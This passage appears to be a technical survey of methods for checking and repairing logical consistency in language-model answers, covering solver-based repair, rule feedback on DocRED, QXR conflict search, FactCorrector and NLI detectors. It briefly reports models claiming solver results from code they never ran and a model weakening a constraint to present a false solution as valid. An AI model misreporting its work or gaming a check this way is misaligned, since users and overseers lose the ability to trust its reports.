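Suppose the premises don't give a time for Meeting A, and the model answers "entailed" when asked whether it is in the morning. A morning meeting is compatible with the premises, so the solver finds no contradiction. The solver also can't detect when the model answers "unknown" to a question that the premises settle. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models do make this second mistake.

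The solver could work out the answers itself from the same formulas, with two checks per question, provided the formulas were right. A statement is entailed if the premises cannot be true together with its negation, and contradicted if they cannot be true together with the statement itself. If both combinations are possible, the answer is "unknown".

Salla and colleagues ran solvers on part of their benchmark to verify the correct answers, and they supply a formal version of every case. A solver could therefore answer these questions directly instead of checking the model's answers. The repair method is more useful when the formal premises are incomplete, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

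### Results with DeepSeek-R1

The benchmark has 390 cases, including scheduling problems, access rules and diagnoses with missing information. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1. "Consistent sets" is the share of question sets whose formulas can all be true together with the premises. Time is relative to direct answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistent sets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
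| Chain of thought | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.55 |

Voting on each question separately was one point more accurate than repair, and the same was true of the other four models in this comparison. But voting left 37% of DeepSeek-R1's sets inconsistent and took nearly twice as long as repair. (The 20 samples presumably ran largely in parallel, so the difference in total computation may be larger.)

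As with BeliefBank, the consistency score measures compliance with the same conditions that the solver enforces, so accuracy is the more independent test. Repair raised accuracy by five points over direct answers, and chain of thought raised it by four without a solver.

Most of the consistency gain comes from withdrawing answers. Averaged over the five models, 52% of sets were consistent before any checking. Changing each clashing answer to "unknown" raised this to 84%, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 78%. Asking the model to try again without showing it the core brought consistency to 88% and accuracy to 79%. Showing it the core brought consistency to 91% and accuracy to 81%.

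Changing every clashing answer to "unknown" should make all the sets consistent, unless the premises conflict. The paper does not explain why 16% remained inconsistent.

Salla and colleagues deny that their gains come from answering "unknown" more often, and report that "unknown" stayed between 16% and 19% of answers for two models. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. In the same table, the solver check alone raised DeepSeek-R1's consistent sets from 62% to 92%. In every 100 sets, 30 more became consistent, and each needed at least one answer changed to "unknown". With 5.1 questions per set, that is at least 30 of 510 answers, so the share of "unknown" should have risen by at least about six percentage points, but the reported increase is one point.

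That table also gives DeepSeek-R1 a starting accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.80 in the main results. For Qwen2.5-72B, the two figures are 0.65 and 0.79. Repair adds three to five points in both tables, but the paper doesn't explain why the starting scores differ so much.

The description of the answer key has a smaller discrepancy. Salla and colleagues write that solvers verified all the labels, but elsewhere they say they ran solvers on only 50 of the 390 cases and relied on three human annotators for the rest. The solvers agreed with the annotators on all 50, so the labels are probably good.

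### When the formula is wrong

All of the solver's results depend on the formulas matching the model's answers. Two annotators judged about 93% of the extracted formulas correct. The paper's text reports eight failures in a sample of 100 cases (92% correct), but the accompanying table lists 12 failures in 160 cases, 40 from each of four categories (92.5% correct).

If that rate holds for each answer and the errors are independent, all five formulas in a set are correct about 70% of the time (0.93⁵). In the other 30% of sets, the solver checks at least one claim that the model did not make.

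Salla and colleagues report that every extraction failure in their sample led to an answer of "unknown", so none made an inconsistent set look consistent. That protection works when the solver rejects a malformed formula, but the solver can't detect a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common errors of this kind, such as dropping a negation, confusing "all" with "some", and reversing an "if" rule. If the room premise were mistranslated as "if the room is over capacity, A and B overlap", both of the model's answers would satisfy it, and the solver would accept them.

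A bad formula can also make a correct answer look wrong. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes this problem in a system that checks proofs about computer programs. When a model translates a correct step into the wrong formula, the prover may receive feedback to fix an error that does not exist.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that models working with legal texts added assumptions the texts didn't contain. The models also sometimes reported "entailment" or "contradiction" as the result of formal code they had not run, although the code gave neither result when run. Salla and colleagues run a solver, which prevents the second error but not the first.

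One safeguard is to check the translation without another language model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a fixed program to derive reference formulas from a linguistic analysis of the sentence. The solver Z3 then tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to them.

### What the feedback should contain

In Salla and colleagues' comparison, showing the model the conflicting formulas raised consistency by three points and accuracy by two. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested the same idea on 77 problems such as scheduling and map colouring. The model writes each problem as a formal program, and a solver looks for a solution. If no solution exists, either the model has mistranslated the problem or the problem is impossible.

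Fourteen of the problems were impossible. When DeepSeek-v3.2 received only a message that no solution existed, it kept editing its program and ended up with false solutions to 11 of them. When it also received a minimal core, it ended up with a false solution to only one. A stronger model, Gemma 4, produced no false solutions with either kind of feedback.

In one of these problems, which Sarkar traces step by step, four regions all border one another, and the task is to colour them with three colours so that no neighbours match. After the bare message, DeepSeek weakened the rule about neighbours and returned a map in which two neighbouring regions had the same colour. After the message with the core, it kept the rule and correctly reported that the problem had no solution.

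The core may not explain all of the improvement. The longer message also included an instruction to leave the program unchanged if the problem was impossible, which the bare message lacked. In the map example, the core was only the rule about neighbours, so naming it gave DeepSeek little new information. Sarkar did not test the instruction without the core.

Reasoning without a solver was more accurate here, just as voting was for Salla and colleagues. Gemma solved 98.7% of the problems with chain of thought and 89.6% with core-guided repair. Almost all of the difference came from scheduling problems, which Gemma repeatedly failed to translate correctly for the solver.

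A concrete example can be more useful to a model than the name of a broken rule. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested both on 65 questions about what a machine must do to operate safely. Feedback with a specific situation where the model's answer failed did 18.5 percentage points better than feedback that only named the violated requirements. But when a set of formulas is unsatisfiable, no situation makes them all true, so a solver can only report which formulas conflict.

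Two related systems also improved both consistency and accuracy. *LogicVault*, which keeps a store of formulas and sends minimal cores back to the model, reduced contradictions by 78% across six models and improved accuracy on three sets of logic questions. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* describes a method that detects conflicts with NLI instead of a solver. Across 17 models, the method raised the share of consistent sets by an average of 6.6 points and accuracy by 2.8 points. The consistency gain is far smaller than Salla and colleagues' 38 points for DeepSeek-R1, though the questions were different.

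### Rules for extracted facts

In Sun's system, the model reads an article and lists facts as triples, such as "Monson, located in, Piscataquis County". Rules can use triples directly, so the system doesn't need to translate them into formulas. A program checks the list against a set of rules and reports any violations.

Sun later revised the paper extensively and retitled it *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* The revision uses stricter rules and reaches a different conclusion about when feedback helps. It tests the system on two collections of articles, DocRED (from Wikipedia) and DWIE (from news reports).

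For DocRED, Sun took 103 candidate rules from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept those that usually held in the dataset's answer key. A rule's condition had to occur at least 20 times in the development data, and its conclusion had to appear in the key at least half the time in both the development and training data. Of the ten rules that passed, two are symmetric (if A is B's spouse, B is A's spouse), seven link opposite relations such as "father" and "child", and one is that a capital is located in the territory it is the capital of. None of the seven candidates that chain two facts together passed.

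Rules selected this way reflect the annotators' habits as well as the facts. When the answer key lists a region as containing a town, it also lists the town as located in that region 82% of the time. The reverse rule holds only 40% of the time, so it failed, although geography supports both rules equally.

For DWIE, Sun kept 25 of the 41 rules that the dataset's creators had written and added ten that allow only one value, such as the rule that a minister serves one government. DocRED has 18 such rules from Wikidata, but the system enforces only three. The others include the rule that a person has one date of birth, under which "1953" and "March 1953" would look like a conflict.

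### Feedback, completion and conflict removal

The basic prompt gives the model the article, a list of the people, places and other entities in it, the permitted relations and an output format. Other versions also ask the model to write out its reasoning, check its answer against the rules, or both. When the program finds a violation, it reports the rule and the missing or conflicting facts, and the model revises its answer, up to three times.

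Sun illustrates the feedback with an article about Monson, Maine. In its first list, the model places Monson in Piscataquis County, Piscataquis County in Maine, and Maine in the United States. A rule that chains locations together would show that two facts are missing: Monson is in Maine, and the county is in the United States. Once the model added those, the next check could find that Monson is in the United States. This example is only meant to show the format. The real system would not have sent this feedback for a DocRED article, because no chaining rule passed the selection.

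After the last round, the program can finish correcting the answers without the model. It adds every fact that the rules imply, repeating until nothing new follows. It then removes conflicts by keeping the first value listed wherever a rule allows just one. The model's own facts come first in the list, so an added fact never displaces one of them. The program removes conflicts last because adding implied facts afterward could restore the deleted ones.

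The table gives F1 for GPT-5.2 on 200 DWIE articles. Reflexion, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification are general methods in which the model criticises its own work, and no program identifies broken rules for it.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One pass | 67.1 |
| One pass with reasoning | 66.4 |
| Rule feedback | 64.4 |
| Reasoning and rule feedback | 69.4 |
| One pass, then automatic completion | 71.1 |
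| Reflexion | 64.8 |
| Self-Refine | 64.7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 58.8 |

The best method asks the model once and applies the rules automatically. It also beat reasoning with rule feedback in two repeat runs, and it cost $2.16 per run instead of $7.85. Applying the rules automatically added 344 facts, of which 254 (74%) were in the answer key. With reasoning and rule feedback, GPT-5.2 added 167 facts listed in the feedback, of which 143 (86%) were in the key. The model's additions were more often correct, perhaps because it could check them against the article, but it added fewer.

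### Consistency without accuracy

The first version of the paper reported a much larger advantage for rule feedback. It used 200 DocRED articles and averaged F1 over articles, so its scores are not directly comparable with the revised version's.

| Method, first version | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 35.1 | – |
| Reflexion | 27.3 | 40.4 |
| Self-Refine | 27.1 | 41.5 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 29.0 | 46.1 |
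| Rule feedback and completion | 46.8 | 98.3 |

Only Sun's method had the automatic completion step, which removes the same violations the consistency score counts. When Sun removed the chaining rules from both the prompt and the completion step, consistency with those rules fell from 96% to 9%. The 98.3% therefore reflects the completion step more than the model.

The revision measures consistency before completion. On DocRED, removing the prompt's hints about symmetric and opposite relations lowered GPT-5.2's consistency with those relations from 58.8% to 44.2%, but F1 rose by 0.1 points. GPT-5.2 had been following the hints, but the extra consistency did not make its list more accurate when scored against DocRED's answer key.

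### True facts marked as errors

DocRED's answer key is missing many facts. It lists 12,275 for 998 articles, while a revised key, Re-DocRED, lists 34,631. The ten rules that Sun selected with the original key's help apply to that key in 1,156 cases, and it breaks them in 211. For example, six of its 82 facts about spouses lack the matching fact in the other direction. If a model lists one direction and adds the other after feedback, scoring against the key can count the added fact as an error even though it must be true.

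Sun scored the same GPT-5.2 predictions against both keys, without automatic completion.

| Method | F1, DocRED | F1, Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 29.8 | 28.6 |
| Rule feedback | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Reasoning and rule feedback | 27.4 | 24.9 |
| Reflexion | 32.7 | 27.7 |
| Self-Refine | 32.9 | 27.2 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 28.7 | 25.6 |

Self-Refine leads on the original key and rule feedback on the revised one. The arithmetic of F1 explains the reversal. F1 can be written as

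F1 = 2 × correct facts listed / (facts listed + facts in the key)

Adding facts raises F1 only if the share that are correct under the answer key is more than half the current F1. Before revision, the rule-feedback version had an F1 of about 29% on both the DocRED and Re-DocRED keys, so more than about 14.5% of the added facts had to be correct. The model then added 359 facts that the feedback had named. Under DocRED's key, 50 of them are correct (13.9%), so the additions slightly lowered F1. Under Re-DocRED's key, 155 are correct (43%), so they raised it.

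Conversely, deleting facts raises F1 if the share of correct facts among them is below half the current score. Self-Refine deleted about 7,000 facts, of which 14% are correct according to DocRED's labels, just below the 15% threshold. According to Re-DocRED's labels, 31% are correct, so Self-Refine deleted too many true facts. Almost half of its gain on DocRED came from writing names in a form that the scoring program could recognise, not from better extraction.

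Even with the better key, the benefit of rule feedback is small. Revision raised F1 by half a point on Re-DocRED, partly because fewer than a third of the articles had a violation that triggered it. The final score was about one point above that of a single pass. Under Sun's corrected test, that difference was not statistically significant, but the lead over the three general methods was.

Missing annotations affect automatic completion in the same way. The facts that automatic completion added to GPT-5.2's lists were about as accurate as the model's own on DWIE and Re-DocRED, but appeared about 30% less accurate on DocRED.

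Re-DocRED is still incomplete. Chen, Shao and Wong (*Re2-DocRED*) added 29,580 verified facts to its training and development data, an increase of 27%. They found these facts partly with rules about opposite relations and relations that tend to occur together. Using Re2-DocRED's answers to grade a system that applies similar rules could repeat the problem with BeliefBank, whose rules supplied some of the correct answers.

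Sun checked Re-DocRED for this problem and found that only 6.8% of the facts added in that dataset follow from the ten rules. These include the facts that rule feedback is most likely to add, such as the reverse of a marriage recorded in only one direction. The overlap does little harm for these facts, since a marriage holds in both directions regardless of how the annotators came to record it.

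## QXR: conflicts that no pair of claims reveals

Ana, Ben and Carl each work either the day shift or the night shift. A list of facts about their workplace includes three claims:

- Ana and Ben work different shifts.
- Ben and Carl work different shifts.
- Ana and Carl work different shifts.

Any two of these claims can be true together. For example, the first two hold if Ana and Carl work days and Ben works nights. But with only two shifts, two of the three people must share one, so the claims can't all be true. ConCoRD's NLI model compares statements in pairs, so it would find no contradiction. Salla and colleagues' solver would find the conflict, but only after a model had translated the claims into formulas.

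*Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proposes QXR, a method that works on the sentences themselves. The paper's revised version is titled *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*. A language model judges whether groups of claims are consistent, a search procedure uses these judgments to find a small set of conflicting claims, and QXR deletes enough of them to end the conflict. On lists built from fact-checking data, QXR kept more of the correct claims than the same model did when asked for a consistent list in one step. But in one of the two main tests, all the conflicts were between pairs of claims, so that test provides little evidence about cases like the three shifts.

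### Why checking pairs is not enough

He and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise with any group of three or more people. If N people are put on N − 1 shifts, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible claims that two particular people work different shifts, one for each pair. Any two of these claims can hold together, but they can't all hold, because at least two people must share a shift.

Checking larger groups doesn't reveal the conflict either, unless the group includes every claim. If we drop any one claim, the two people it names can share a shift, and the other claims can all be true together. With four people and three shifts, there are six claims, and any five of them are consistent.

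Conflicts like this also arise when a model puts events in order. "A came before B", "B came before C" and "C came before A" form a loop, though any two of them are compatible. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) had models compare the dates of 20 items two at a time, then estimated how many comparisons would have to be reversed to fit all the items into one order. For a set of ancient items, the figure was 9.5% of the pairs for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.7% for o4-mini. Some of these may be contradictions within a single pair, where a model changed its answer when the two items swapped places, so the figures don't measure how common loops are.

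Pairwise checking also raises false alarms, and these accumulate with the number of pairs. A list of 30 claims has 435 pairs. If the checker wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of compatible pairs, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one contradiction in about 99% of consistent lists of that length.

*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) compared having GPT-4o check every pair of sentences with having it check the whole set at once. One of the paper's datasets includes conflicts that appear only when three sentences are taken together, for instance that a train arrives at either 8 or 9, that it doesn't arrive at 8, and that it doesn't arrive at 9. GPT-4o's F1, averaged over consistent and inconsistent sets, was 0.49 when it checked pairs and 0.71 when it checked the whole set.

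In their other dataset, every inconsistent set contains two answers that directly contradict each other, so a perfect pairwise checker would make no mistakes. GPT-4o still scored only 0.57 when checking pairs, compared with 0.93 when checking whole sets. Song and colleagues report that pairwise checking tended to call sets inconsistent, which suggests that many of its errors were false alarms.

### Narrowing a list to one conflict

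He and colleagues argue that when a model reads the whole list at once, its verdict becomes less reliable as the list grows, and an answer of "inconsistent" doesn't show which claims conflict. QXR therefore looks for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, such as the three claims about shifts.

The search procedure is QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 to explain why a set of formal constraints has no solution. Adding claims to an inconsistent group can't make it consistent, so if half of a list is inconsistent by itself, the search can ignore the other half.

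Suppose the list has eight claims, and the judge knows that everyone works either days or nights:

1. Ana is a nurse.
2. Ana and Ben work different shifts.
3. Ben lives in Leeds.
4. The ward has twelve beds.
5. Ben and Carl work different shifts.
6. Ana and Carl work different shifts.
7. Carl started in May.
8. The ward opened in 2019.

If the judge makes no mistakes, the search goes as follows.

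| Step | Claims shown to the judge | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | inconsistent | the list contains a conflict |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | consistent | part of the conflict is in 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 to 8 | consistent | part of it is in 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 2 to 8 | inconsistent | 1 is not needed, so 2 is |
| 5 | 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | inconsistent | 3 and 4 are not needed |
| 6 | 2 | consistent | the rest of the conflict is in 5 to 8 |
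| 7 | 2, 7, 8 | consistent | part of it is in 5 and 6 |
| 8 | 2, 6, 7, 8 | consistent | 5 is needed |
| 9 | 2, 5, 7, 8 | consistent | 6 is needed |
| 10 | 2, 5, 6 | inconsistent | 7 and 8 are not needed |

The search returns claims 2, 5 and 6 after ten questions. Comparing all the pairs would have taken 28 questions and found nothing.

The search must discard claims when the others already conflict, as in steps 4, 5 and 10. The pseudocode in the first version of the paper omits the check for whether the others conflict, so following it literally would return the entire list as the conflict. The revised version includes the check.

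QuickXplain was widely used for years before Rodler (2020) published a proof in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*. Rodler remarks that even experienced computer scientists often struggle to see why the method works. If a list contains several conflicts, the search returns only one. Rodler's eight-item example contains two overlapping conflicts of three items each, and the procedure finds only one of them.

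### The number of questions

Finding a conflict of k claims in a list of n takes on the order of k log n questions, because the search repeatedly halves the list to locate each conflicting claim. This is close to the fewest possible. Thirty claims contain 435 pairs, so any search needs at least nine yes-or-no questions to be sure of finding the conflicting pair. For a conflict of three claims, there are 4,060 possibilities and the minimum is twelve.

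The saving grows with the length of the list. Going from 30 claims to 100 raises the number of pairs from 435 to 4,950, but it raises log n by only about a third. The saving is smaller when conflicts are large. In the example with four people and three shifts, all six claims belong to the conflict, so there is nothing to discard.

These figures are for a single conflict. QXR must repeat the search for each further conflict and check the list again after each deletion. He and colleagues give an upper bound for the whole procedure but don't report how many calls it made in their experiments.

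### Deleting claims

After finding a conflict, QXR removes at least one of the claims involved. If there are several conflicts, it tries to limit deletions by removing the claim that appears in the most conflicts, then repeating this for those that remain. This shortcut may delete more claims than necessary, but the smallest set whose removal would resolve every conflict can be hard to compute.

Suppose the list above also contains a ninth claim, that Ana and Ben both work nights. Claim 2 now appears in two conflicts, one with claim 9 and one with claims 5 and 6. Deleting claim 2 resolves both conflicts, so QXR would select it for deletion.

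But suppose that Ana works days, while Ben and Carl work nights. QXR would then have deleted claim 2, which is true, and kept claims 5 and 9, which are false. The remaining list is still consistent, because every claim on it would be true if Ana and Ben worked nights and Carl worked days.

QXR uses only the judge's verdicts about which claims are consistent with one another. Unlike BeliefBank and ConCoRD, it has no confidence scores, so it gives a claim from an official rota no priority over one from a rumour. As He and colleagues note, QXR could instead give each claim a weight and minimise the total weight deleted.

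The experiments hardly test this way of choosing deletions. QXR can divide a list into groups, for example by document or event, and find one conflict in each group before it deletes anything. The experiments treated the whole list as one group, so each round found one conflict and every claim in it was tied. The paper doesn't specify how QXR broke the ties. Handling conflicts one at a time can also delete more claims than necessary. If claim A conflicts separately with B, C and D, deleting A would end all three conflicts, but QXR might delete B, C and D instead.

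### When the judge makes a mistake

He and colleagues prove that QXR always ends with a consistent list if the judge is never wrong. With an imperfect judge, they prove only that no conflict QXR found will remain in full. QXR may still miss some conflicts and report others that aren't real.

One wrong verdict can make the search return an irrelevant claim. Suppose that at step 5 the judge wrongly calls claims 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 consistent. The search then proceeds as if the conflict must involve claim 3 or claim 4. It tests the same group with claim 4 added, and the judge correctly finds a conflict. The search therefore counts claim 4 as part of the conflict and eventually returns claims 2, 4, 5 and 6. QXR might then delete claim 4, which says that the ward has twelve beds and has nothing to do with anyone's shift.

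Here the judge contradicted itself by accepting a group and then rejecting a larger one for a conflict that both contained. A language model can make this mistake, though a perfect judge can't. The risk increases with every question. If each verdict has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, all ten verdicts in the example are right only 60% of the time.

Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote would help if its errors were random. Five votes would reduce a 10% error rate to less than 1%. But a model that misreads a sentence once may well misread it every time. He and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest consulting different models instead. In their experiments with QXR, they asked each question once.

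QXR also relies on the kind of verdict it was designed to avoid, a verdict about a long list of claims. In the example, three of the first four questions concern at least six of the eight claims. QXR finishes when the judge labels the whole remaining list consistent, so if the judge misses a contradiction, the contradiction stays.

In a related setting, *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) calculates how far a single mistake can spread. It studies programs that accept a model's yes-or-no answers one by one and skip any question whose answer already follows from earlier ones. Suppose three records, A, B and C, describe the same publication. If the model correctly matches A with B but wrongly answers that B and C differ, the program infers that A and C differ too. Two of its three conclusions are then wrong, yet all three are consistent with each other.

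How far an error spreads depends on how many facts each rule connects. If every rule links just two facts and the questions come in random order, one wrong answer leads to one wrong conclusion on average, no more than if the program had asked every question. Rules with two premises, such as "if a whale is a fish, and fish have gills, then a whale has gills", can be much worse. Suppose 100 rules share the false premise that a whale is a fish, and the model would get only that question wrong. By Gui and Shen's formula, in about 91% of question orders the earlier answers rule the premise out, so the program never asks about it and makes no mistake. In the other 9%, it accepts the premise and ends up with 101 wrong conclusions, one for each rule plus the premise itself. The average over all orders is about nine. QXR doesn't infer answers this way, but a judge's mistake can likewise leave it with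 a consistent list that contains more errors than before.

### Results with five judges

He and colleagues built test lists from VitaminC and FEVER, two collections of claims for fact-checking research. Each VitaminC list has 30 claims, of which 24 to 28 are compatible. The researchers added the other two to six, each of which contradicts one other claim. The FEVER lists combine supported claims with up to eight refuted claims and the evidence against them.

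For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the whole list and asked it to return the claims that could all be true together. The table shows the results for VitaminC. Precision and recall compare the claims each method kept with the correct list.

| Judge | One-step precision | One-step recall | QXR precision | QXR recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 97.9 | 85.4 | 95.6 | 97.5 |
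| Claude 4 | 95.6 | 87.7 | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.0 | 73.0 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.4 | 92.6 | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| Mistral Large | 95.5 | 60.3 | 96.8 | 97.8 |

When asked for a consistent list in one step, the models discarded many claims that had nothing wrong with them. QXR avoided most of these losses, but its precision was slightly lower with four of the five judges. Results were similar on FEVER, where QXR's F1 was between 97.6 and 98.5, compared with 84.8 to 97.6 for the one-step method.

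The one-step method is a weak baseline, though. If the VitaminC lists have 26 correct claims on average, the midpoint of the range, a method that deleted nothing would have a precision of 87%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 93. The one-step method had a lower F1 than this with every judge except GPT-OSS-120B. QXR's F1 was 96.0 to 98.1, about three to five points higher than deleting nothing.

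The same assumption allows a rough estimate of what QXR missed. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, QXR kept almost all of the 26 correct claims and about 1.2 of the four added ones. Because it deleted so few correct claims, at least one contradiction per list must usually have survived in full. With Mistral Large, the corresponding figure is about 0.3. QXR stops only when the judge approves the remaining list, so the judges must often have approved lists that still contained a contradiction.

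By the estimate above, at least four-fifths of the claims QXR deleted were the added ones. This is odd because QXR has no stated way to distinguish an added claim from the claim it contradicts, so it should have deleted the wrong one about half the time. That would have removed about two correct claims per list and lowered recall to around 92%. Perhaps the added claims' position in the list made QXR delete them when there was a tie. The judges may also have recognised some of these claims as false and called them inconsistent for that reason, in which case QXR was partly using the judges' knowledge of the world. The paper doesn't discuss this.

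Only the smaller synthetic test definitely includes conflicts among three claims. Some are loops of events, and others combine a rule that exactly one of three things is true with two claims that break it. On this test, QXR had a precision of 66.4% and a recall of 87.8%, and its F1 of 72.4 was far below its scores on the other tests. The one-step method deleted too little this time, with a precision of 51.5% and a recall of 99.3%.

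Part of the drop may come from the scoring. Deleting any one claim breaks a loop of three, but the answer key accepts only one choice. A method that repaired every loop by deleting a claim at random would match the key a third of the time. The score therefore depends both on whether the final list was consistent and on whether it was the particular consistent list the researchers had chosen.

He and colleagues also tried four other prompts for the one-step method, including chain of thought and worked examples, but none gave a large improvement. They ran these tests on a subset of the VitaminC lists and didn't rerun QXR on it, so the comparison with QXR is only approximate. With the original prompt, Claude 3.7's F1 was 90.9 on all the lists but 79.7 on the subset, a bigger difference than most of the gaps between prompts.

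### Correcting claims with outside evidence

Checking the staff rota would show which of the three claims about shifts is false. Evidence from outside the list can also expose a false claim that conflicts with none of the others, such as the wrong number of beds. QXR would keep that claim however good the judge is at spotting contradictions.

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence in this way to correct long answers. It splits an answer into short claims and searches Google for passages about each one. A language model then estimates whether each passage entails or contradicts each claim, and how the passages relate to one another. The system combines these relations into a probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts with a probability of 50%, regardless of the base model's confidence in it, while passages from reliable sources start at 99%.

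Claims that end up below 50% count as false, and claims that stay at exactly 50% count as unverified. A language model rewrites the answer using the false claims, the passages connected to them, and the unverified claims. FactCorrector keeps the new version if a larger share of its claims has support, and repeats the process until that share is high enough or stops rising.

The main test, VELI5, uses answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the answers in the full dataset come from the forum, and a language model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. The table gives the percentage of claims that had support before and after correction. The last two columns give results for two simpler methods, in which the model rewrites the answer from memory or from search results for the question as a whole.

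| Model | Before | FactCorrector | From memory | Question search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 97 | 95 | 96 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70 | 93 | 91 | 91 |
| Granite 4.0 | 74 | 93 | 94 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62 | 84 | 72 | 79 |

Evidence added little here for three of the four models, which did almost as well from memory. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen similar Reddit threads in training. Evidence mattered more for biographies. Rewriting from memory made the biographies less accurate with Granite and GPT-OSS-120B, while FactCorrector improved them with all four models. But the simple question search did slightly better than FactCorrector with two of the models, so most of the benefit for biographies seems to come from having evidence rather than from the network of relations.

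Checking individual claims worked better than the question search when the original text was already right. One test used 100 true claims with a mixture of supporting and conflicting passages, so the ideal correction was no change. FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 60% to 87% of the claims, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 13% for the question search. RAC, an earlier system that checks each claim against its own passages without a network, preserved 73% to 87%.

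The scores for the share of supported claims favour FactCorrector, because the program that measures them also guides its corrections. A human evaluation of 30 answers from VELI5 was less favourable. FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims, but it preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones and lost 27.7%. The answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so it fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims per answer.

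## How reliably entailment and contradiction are detected

ConCoRD, QXR and FactCorrector all rely on a model to classify whether statements entail or contradict one another. Language models classify about 80% to 90% of standard test pairs correctly. But most pairs in a large batch of answers have no logical relation, so even a detector with a low error rate can flag more false relations than true ones.

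### Benchmark pairs and a model's own answers

SNLI, one of the main NLI benchmarks, pairs photo captions with sentences that crowdworkers wrote. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) tested six language models on 1,000 of these pairs. Accuracy ranged from 82.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 89.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Smaller models trained specifically for NLI exceed 90% on general benchmarks but do worse on unfamiliar text. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), one such model scored only 66.3% on a test of entailment from statute law.

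A model's own answers vary more than captions, which are short and similar in form. The best evidence about such answers comes from research on uncertainty, where a system samples several answers to one question and groups those that entail each other. Many groups suggest that the model is unsure. For *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), one person sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions by meaning. A small NLI model agreed with that person on 85% of pairs when a question's answers had several meanings. When the answers all meant the same, it agreed on 89%, so it missed 11% of those equivalent pairs.

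Between them, two audits of NLI models found both missed equivalences and wrong merges. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that an NLI model grouped Llama-3.1-8B's answers with 94% accuracy, and that most of its mistakes were missed equivalences between vague refusals. *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs that an NLI model had merged and found that 8% clearly did not belong together.

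Differences in length cause much larger errors. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested NLI models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". The average similarity score was only 0.29, and it was 0.27 when one answer was a full sentence and the other a bare name.

All these figures are for equivalence between answers to the same question. ConCoRD also uses contradictions and one-way entailments between answers to different questions, which these studies did not test.

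### Noticing a contradiction

Some language models that handle entailment well miss nearly every contradiction. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested 18 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Seven detected no contradictions, and only two detected at least half. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model followed all 2,053 chains of the form "A relates to B, B relates to C, so A relates to C" but failed all 4,957 cases that required detecting a contradiction.

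Larger size alone does not make models reliable at detecting contradictions. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model also scored zero on contradictions, apparently because it just continued the chain of inferences. None of the reasoning models in that test reached 95%. Lin and colleagues gave models contradictory descriptions of a fictional place and asked them either to infer where something was or to point out the conflict. GPT-4o pointed out the conflict in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%.

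These models had to notice a problem while doing another task. A detector's task is easier because the system asks it directly how two statements relate. In *ConflictScore* (2026), a procedure that uses GPT-5.4-mini to look for conflicting evidence found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in 3.75% of the cases that had none. But the procedure took its evidence from documents, not from the model's own answers.

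### Negation, quantities and missing context

In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), most models were almost perfect on positive prompts, and all did significantly worse on negated ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy also changed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or with the word "not". ConCoRD avoids some of this trouble by writing its yes-or-no statements in positive form.

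Words like "all" and "some" can cause a detector to miss relations. GPT-5.4 often answered "Cannot be determined" on Gu and Chen's questions of this kind, and a detector that gave that answer would report no relation.

Two different numbers contradict each other only if they measure the same thing at the same time and in the same way. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) includes these conditions in its definition of a contradiction. Without them, a detector could wrongly report a contradiction between a town's population figures for 1990 and 2020.

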